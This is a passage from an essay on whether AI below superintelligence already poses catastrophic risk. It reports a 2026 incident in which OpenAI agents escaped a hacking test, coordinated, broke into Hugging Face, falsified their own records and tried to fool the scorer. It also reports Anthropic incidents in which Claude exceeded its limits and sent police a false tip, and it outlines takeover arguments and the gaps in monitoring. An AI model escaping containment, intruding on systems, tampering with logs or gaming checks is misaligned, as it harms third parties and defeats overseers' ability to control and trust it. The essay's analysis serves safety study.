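The speed of correction matters too. Under the rules from August, OpenAI's monitoring system aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are supposed to halt the work. An hour may be fast enough for today's systems but too slow for a much faster one. By November the company was training models offline and could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese-language report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Those 35 seconds do not include the time a person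 or program needs to recognise the danger and give the order.

The pauses were also short and voluntary. The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. OpenAI itself has said it doubts that the field has made enough progress "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes that the whole industry will slow down (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

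OpenAI now wants developers to prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning on the most advanced models. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument required in aviation and nuclear power. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI concedes that such arguments are harder to make rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability adds its own complexity. This weakness would be extreme in a safety case for the critical try, because all the evidence would come from systems that could not have prevented a correction.

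### Stopping before the critical try

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute conclude that people should stop well before that point. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. The researchers think humanity could probably survive even unprecedented catastrophes from the misuse of AI or from wars over it, but not systems able to disempower people permanently. That difference is their main reason for accepting restrictions they admit would usually be a bad idea.

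The treaty would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Developers had already passed the upper limit when the researchers wrote; the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could go on using existing models, but nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

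The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms. The computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold a year, so ten more years at that rate would cut it by a factor of about 59,000. Ordinary computers might then be enough to train a dangerous system, and monitoring data centres would no longer help.

Scher and colleagues think it would be a mistake to wait for clearer signs of danger, because nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous. If developers trained one that could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control every use of it and any further training. The halt is meant to come even before anyone builds human-level AI that could automate AI research, since such a system might lead to superintelligence within months or a few years. The treaty would therefore rule out the plan of building human-level AI first and using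 it to solve alignment. Scher and colleagues grant that this plan might work if companies were much more cautious, but call it an irresponsible gamble.

People can lift a halt that turns out to be unnecessary, but they could not undo a failed critical try. Suppose that building superintelligence now carries a 10 per cent risk of losing everything, and that ten years of research would reduce it to 5 per cent. Waiting is then worthwhile if the losses from delay are less than roughly 5 per cent of everything at stake. But some of those losses would also be irreversible, because people would die of diseases that more capable AI could have helped to cure. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that governments might abuse their powers under the treaty, and that a secret project might build superintelligence anyway.

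They suggest lifting the halt once the field has a years-long record of solving alignment-related problems and experts agree that the methods work. That record would come from systems weak enough to study safely. With more time, researchers could develop better theories and find more mistakes, but they still could not test the methods on a system able to defeat its makers. Unless people decided never to build superintelligence, somebody would still have to make the critical try.

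## Whether the risk already exists below superintelligence

Any plan to stop before the critical try, or to prepare for it with weaker AI, assumes that the weaker AI is reasonably safe. Premise 6 is much the same claim, because it denies that the first five premises all hold for human-level AI. People could argue about this only in theory until the summer of 2026, when agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) got out of a test environment at OpenAI and attacked another company, leaving unusually detailed records of their actions.

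### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could hack. In the test, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. The company ran tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in an isolated environment without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents got out, shared what they learned on an improvised message board, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also broke into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. An unreleased research model, comparable in scale to the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of this.

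OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the records. Two were from METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one was from the safety organisation Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They divided up the work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing the test, because the results would help the others.

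The damage was small for an intrusion on this scale. Hugging Face said it had lost several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, according to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. OpenAI's security monitoring first raised an alert on 19 July, the day agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Staff connected the two intrusions a day later.

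### Impossible tasks and an imaginary check

Most of the agents involved were stuck. Before July, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22 per cent), yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident. Wijk and colleagues explain that many ExploitGym tasks are unintentionally impossible to complete in the permitted way, because the specified flaw does not give an attacker enough access. The result fits the experiments of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, in which models broke rules far more often once the official route was blocked.

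The outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked, though OpenAI calls attempts to look up solutions online a primary driver of the incident. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have submitted their flags and passed. Instead they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra compares them to students who steal an answer key and then hunt for the surveillance footage that could expose them.

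The agents overoptimised a proxy that existed only in their reasoning. They were very good at hacking but showed very poor judgement.

Some agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts the investigators studied contained false entries, all of them small tests of the technique. Whenever agents gave a reason for wanting to tamper, it was to deceive the automated scorer, not people. This is only mildly reassuring, because a record that fools the scorer might also fool a person.

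A small minority of agents opposed the attack or parts of it. Some read the board, called the attack unethical and left. Others stayed but objected to particular tactics, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. But of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon took part. Many had recognised that the attack was outside their task and wrong. One paused over this, then went ahead after another agent posted an approval it had no authority to give. These agents often understood what their makers would have wanted, but this made little difference to what they did.

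### Unintended actions by Claude

Anthropic found less dramatic behaviour in its own model, Claude, during tests and everyday internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) sorts the cases into four groups. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that was meant to require a fee or an access token, and got round limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

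Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent Philadelphia police an invented sighting through a web form for tips about an unsolved murder. The model had been assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions banned logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The tip went to spam, and nobody told the police where it had come from for more than two months.

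Most of the cases in Anthropic's report were what the company calls persistence, according to a Korean-language summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). Claude could not finish a task as given, and worked around the restriction when it should have stopped. None of these tasks was about hacking, so they are better evidence about ordinary use than the July incident. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures. It turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

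Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that its targets were real, and was sometimes willing to do harm in narrow pursuit of a task.

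It is hard to say how common any of this is. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access and found three incidents, or about one per 47,000 transcripts. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21 per cent) when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested it with internet access deliberately switched on. The models and tasks differed, so the two figures don't show a trend, but they do show that the rate in one set of tests is a poor predictor of the rate in another.

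### Poor engineering

Carelessness by the companies may explain these incidents, and it fits Anthropic's four hacking incidents well. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out", since someone had left the connection open.

OpenAI made more mistakes, and by its own account it had plenty of warning. In late May an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The evaluation continued after a further alert in June, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. While repairing the damage, the security team happened to erase the message board, but those in charge did not realise it had existed. Training had also sometimes rewarded the research model for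 probing its environment. Stephen Casper of Harvard University told Scientific American that the test appeared "not particularly well sandboxed and not particularly well monitored".

OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the test would show what the models could do. Afterwards it built a new test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. The tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning, which was not running on these evaluations, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This may slightly overstate how well the monitoring would have worked, because OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident.

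Even after a hundredfold reduction, some attackers could remain among as many agents as OpenAI was running. If one agent in 100 would otherwise attack infrastructure, then 20,000 agents would include about 200 attackers. The safeguards would cut this to two on average, with a 14 per cent chance of none. One may be enough to cause trouble, because the July message board began with a single agent asking for help, and more than 50 others were posting on it within a few hours, though agents with safeguards would presumably have been slower to join.

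The finding is also partly about alignment, because instructions change what a model tries to do. The hundredfold figure does not measure how well OpenAI's environment would have contained agents that ignored their instructions.

### Agents that outrun their containers

The other reading is that optimisation had begun to defeat containment, even though the agents were much less capable than people in many ways. OpenAI had tested this environment and believed it was secure. The agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system in early July, and the agents escaped again within days.

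OpenAI wasn't doing anything unusual, either. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who used to work at Meta, told Scientific American that the industry had run tests like this for years, and that the difference now was the models' ability. If a familiar practice becomes dangerous because the systems have improved, calling it carelessness is fair but incomplete. The level of care required has risen and will probably rise again. Cotra told Axios that focusing only on secure test environments is a "losing battle", because the agents will be much more capable in six months and, with the same motives, will look just as hard for holes. OpenAI's second training pause gives her view some support, because it came only weeks after the company had strengthened its isolation.

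Saxe also thought OpenAI should have completely isolated the test environment. That would probably have contained these agents, but it would have made the test harder to run, because agents often need to install software to do their work. A company also cannot isolate an agent it sells to answer email or book flights.

The engineering reading explains why the July incident happened when it did and lasted so long, while the other reading explains why similar mistakes had mattered less before. Neither shows that the agents were uncontainable, because the barrier that failed was mediocre and nobody knows whether a good one would have held. But the incident does show that agents below superintelligence can pursue a flawed target too far and work against the limits on them. These agents misunderstood how the test was scored and got in each other's way, so they clearly did not need general intelligence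 beyond the human level. High skill in one relevant field, persistence and large numbers of agents were enough.

People could still correct the failure. Hugging Face cut the agents off, and OpenAI took the research model out of use and encrypted it. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That seems too pessimistic, given how many smaller incidents companies reported in the following three months. But later agents may hide their actions more carefully, and these agents had operated for eleven days before OpenAI's alarm went off.

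### Human-level AI in vast numbers

According to three well-known arguments, people could lose everything even if no single AI became superintelligent, or even if no AI escaped. The writer Holden Karnofsky made the argument based on the number of AIs in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022).

Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky therefore expects that whoever trains the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. If training takes 10³⁰ operations and one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 3 × 10²¹ a year, the computing used for training could run roughly 300 million copies for a year, a workforce almost as large as the population of the United States. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computing, it could still run three million.

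Karnofsky does not assume that any one copy of the AI is brighter than a capable person. He argues that the copies together could earn money, do research, break into computers and recruit human helpers. If they shared an aim that conflicted with people's, they would try to get hold of computers and equipment that nobody could switch off, and people would then face something like a hostile country. If he is right, premises 4 and 5 could be true of human-level AI, and premise 6 would be false.

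The July incident is a small-scale test of one of his assumptions, that copies would work together. Most of the agents that found the message board cooperated, though nobody at OpenAI had asked them to. But they were only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands running. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that similar agents could not have reached alone, however long they ran. The agents never found the general method of fooling the scorer that they were looking for, though. They duplicated work and ignored each other's requests to pause, and some crashed their own environments. The refusals also show that copies of one model do not always act together.

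Someone who thinks the danger arises only with superintelligence can answer that Karnofsky has described a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence by comparison with large groups of experts, and a well-organised population of 300 million expert-level copies would probably meet their standard. This answer preserves the claim, but it also implies that a company could have a superintelligence within days of finishing its first human-level system, by running more copies. The long period in which people hope to study AGI safely might then not exist.

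A better reply is that the copies depend on computers that people control until they have hardware of their own. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at once, including the main coordinators of the Hugging Face attack, and activity then fell sharply. The investigators do not know why the agents stopped, but they suspect that some outside process ended the runs. A population of human-level copies would have the same weakness until it escaped, and it would have to plan its escape while being watched by people and other AI systems, without being much cleverer than either. A superintelligence might need only one copy and a few minutes to escape. The reply is convincing for a few thousand agents in one company's data centre, but much less so if businesses around the world depend on millions of copies, because switching them all off would then be a disaster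 in itself.

### Losing control by degrees

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might come to depend on AI in this way, and argues that they could lose control without any AI rebelling. The economy, the state and culture serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. This dependence gives ordinary people some influence even where nobody intended it.

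If AI can do people's work more cheaply, their influence over companies and governments fades. A government that draws most of its revenue from taxing AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens think, much as some states that live on oil revenue neglect theirs. Kulveit and colleagues also expect the changes to reinforce each other. Companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence politicians, who can then change the rules to favour those companies. Anyone who refuses to hand work over to AI will tend to lose to competitors who use it.

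Each step in handing decisions to AI can look harmless. If people hand over a tenth of their remaining decisions every year, they keep 90 per cent after one year but only 12 per cent after twenty. No single year contains a critical try, and containment never fails, because people give up control voluntarily.

The investigation of the July incident is a small example of how this starts, because people relied on an AI's account of what AI had done. The investigators had six days and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack. This was sensible, since Wijk and colleagues say the work would have been completely infeasible in the time without AI. But they found that these agents made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. Wijk and colleagues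 did not notice any lies, but say they might have missed them.

Defenders of the original claim can accept almost all of this and still call it a different danger. Kulveit and colleagues need neither premise 3 nor premise 4, since their argument works even if every system obeys its owner and would not escape containment. Their argument does lead to something like premise 5, because people who have lost their influence cannot easily vote or bargain to get it back. But the loss takes years, and for much of that time people could still pass laws, tax AI or keep certain decisions for themselves. They would not have that time after a superintelligence escaped. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would add that AI will not stay near the human level long enough for people to lose their influence this slowly.

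The two dangers may also be more connected than this reply suggests. Amadori and colleagues describe an "extinction doctrine" whose routes to disaster include both gradual surrender and a sudden takeover by a system that had seemed cooperative. A society that has already handed its power stations and armies to AI would have little chance of containing a superintelligence that arrived later.

### Power in anyone's hands

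In *ASI existential risk*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would give to whoever used it, and that the debate about rogue systems concentrates on the wrong thing. His example is a doomsday cult that asks a superintelligence for help making and releasing a deadly virus. The system would cause this harm by doing exactly what its users want, without escaping their control.

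The argument rests on what Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis, that some cheap and easily made technology could destroy humanity. Nobody knows of such a "recipe for ruin", as Nielsen calls it, but nothing in physics or biology rules one out. Nielsen thinks that anyone who understands the world deeply enough to cure diseases will also learn how to do terrible things. Quantum mechanics, for instance, led to both much of modern medicine and nuclear weapons. A superintelligence could discover in a few years what people might have taken centuries to find, or never found at all.

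Developers can train their systems to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen expects this to be unstable, because armies will want systems without such limits, and so will some people who value open inquiry. Limits are also cheap to remove. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made a freely available model far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus. Nielsen suspects that much work on alignment increases the danger, because it speeds up progress towards powerful AI without making the world less vulnerable.

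Very few people want to destroy the world, but even a tiny fraction of a large user base could be too many. If a billion people had access and one in ten million tried, there would be 100 attempts. Safeguards that stopped 99 per cent of them would still let one through on average.

Nielsen assumes that superintelligence already exists, so he does not claim that human-level AI would be enough to create the risk. But he agrees with an imagined sceptic that his real worry is scientific ingenuity in the service of destruction. On that view, the danger should grow gradually as AI makes expertise easier to obtain, with no sudden jump at superintelligence. OpenAI's expectations about hacking give this view some support. The company expects many other models, including freely available ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon, and warns that people may use them for deliberate attacks.

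Those who worry mainly about containment have a good answer, which is that people who misuse AI have enemies who also have AI, and most of humanity would be on the side of the defence. Nielsen calls a version of this the best sceptical response. Societies have usually dealt with dangerous technologies as problems arose, by controlling materials, policing and signing treaties, and AI could help them do so again. He replies that the dangers may come too fast for institutions to adapt, and that defence is sometimes much harder than attack. He may well be right about engineered diseases. But defenders against an uncontainable superintelligence might not have a trustworthy AI of equal ability, which would make that case worse.

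The other answer is that containment also helps against misuse. A company that cannot contain its system cannot control who uses it, so a good container is necessary for limiting access. It is not sufficient, because Nielsen is right that a perfect container with a careless owner would not protect anyone. The danger he describes is real and may turn out to be larger than that of a rogue system, but premises 3 and 4 are not about it.

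### The premises in four cases

The table applies premises 1 to 5 to four kinds of system, assuming in each case that the target is flawed. Stockfish is an example of a narrow superhuman system. The entries for the 2026 agents rest on evidence, but those in the last two columns are judgements about systems nobody has observed. The column for human-level AI assumes millions of copies that can communicate.

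| Premise | Narrow superhuman systems | 2026 agents | Human-level AI in large numbers | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It optimises very strongly | Yes, in one field | Yes in some fields, such as hacking; poorly in others | Probably, on work that copies can divide | Yes, unless people build it to search less hard |
| 2. Strong optimisation of a flawed target does great harm | Rarely, because it can affect so little | Real harm, but limited so far | Possible, especially if people depend on it | Likely if it can act widely |
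| 3. It tends to work against its limits | No | Sometimes, mostly when it cannot finish a task | Plausible, but copies may disagree | Likely when it expects to succeed, unless training prevents it |
| 4. No practical container would hold it during use | No | Not shown; mediocre containers have failed | Uncertain; harder as the copies spread | Probable for open-ended work, but unproved |
| 5. People could not correct the failure | No | No; people have corrected the failures so far | Uncertain; depends on who controls the computers | Probable if it escapes and resists |
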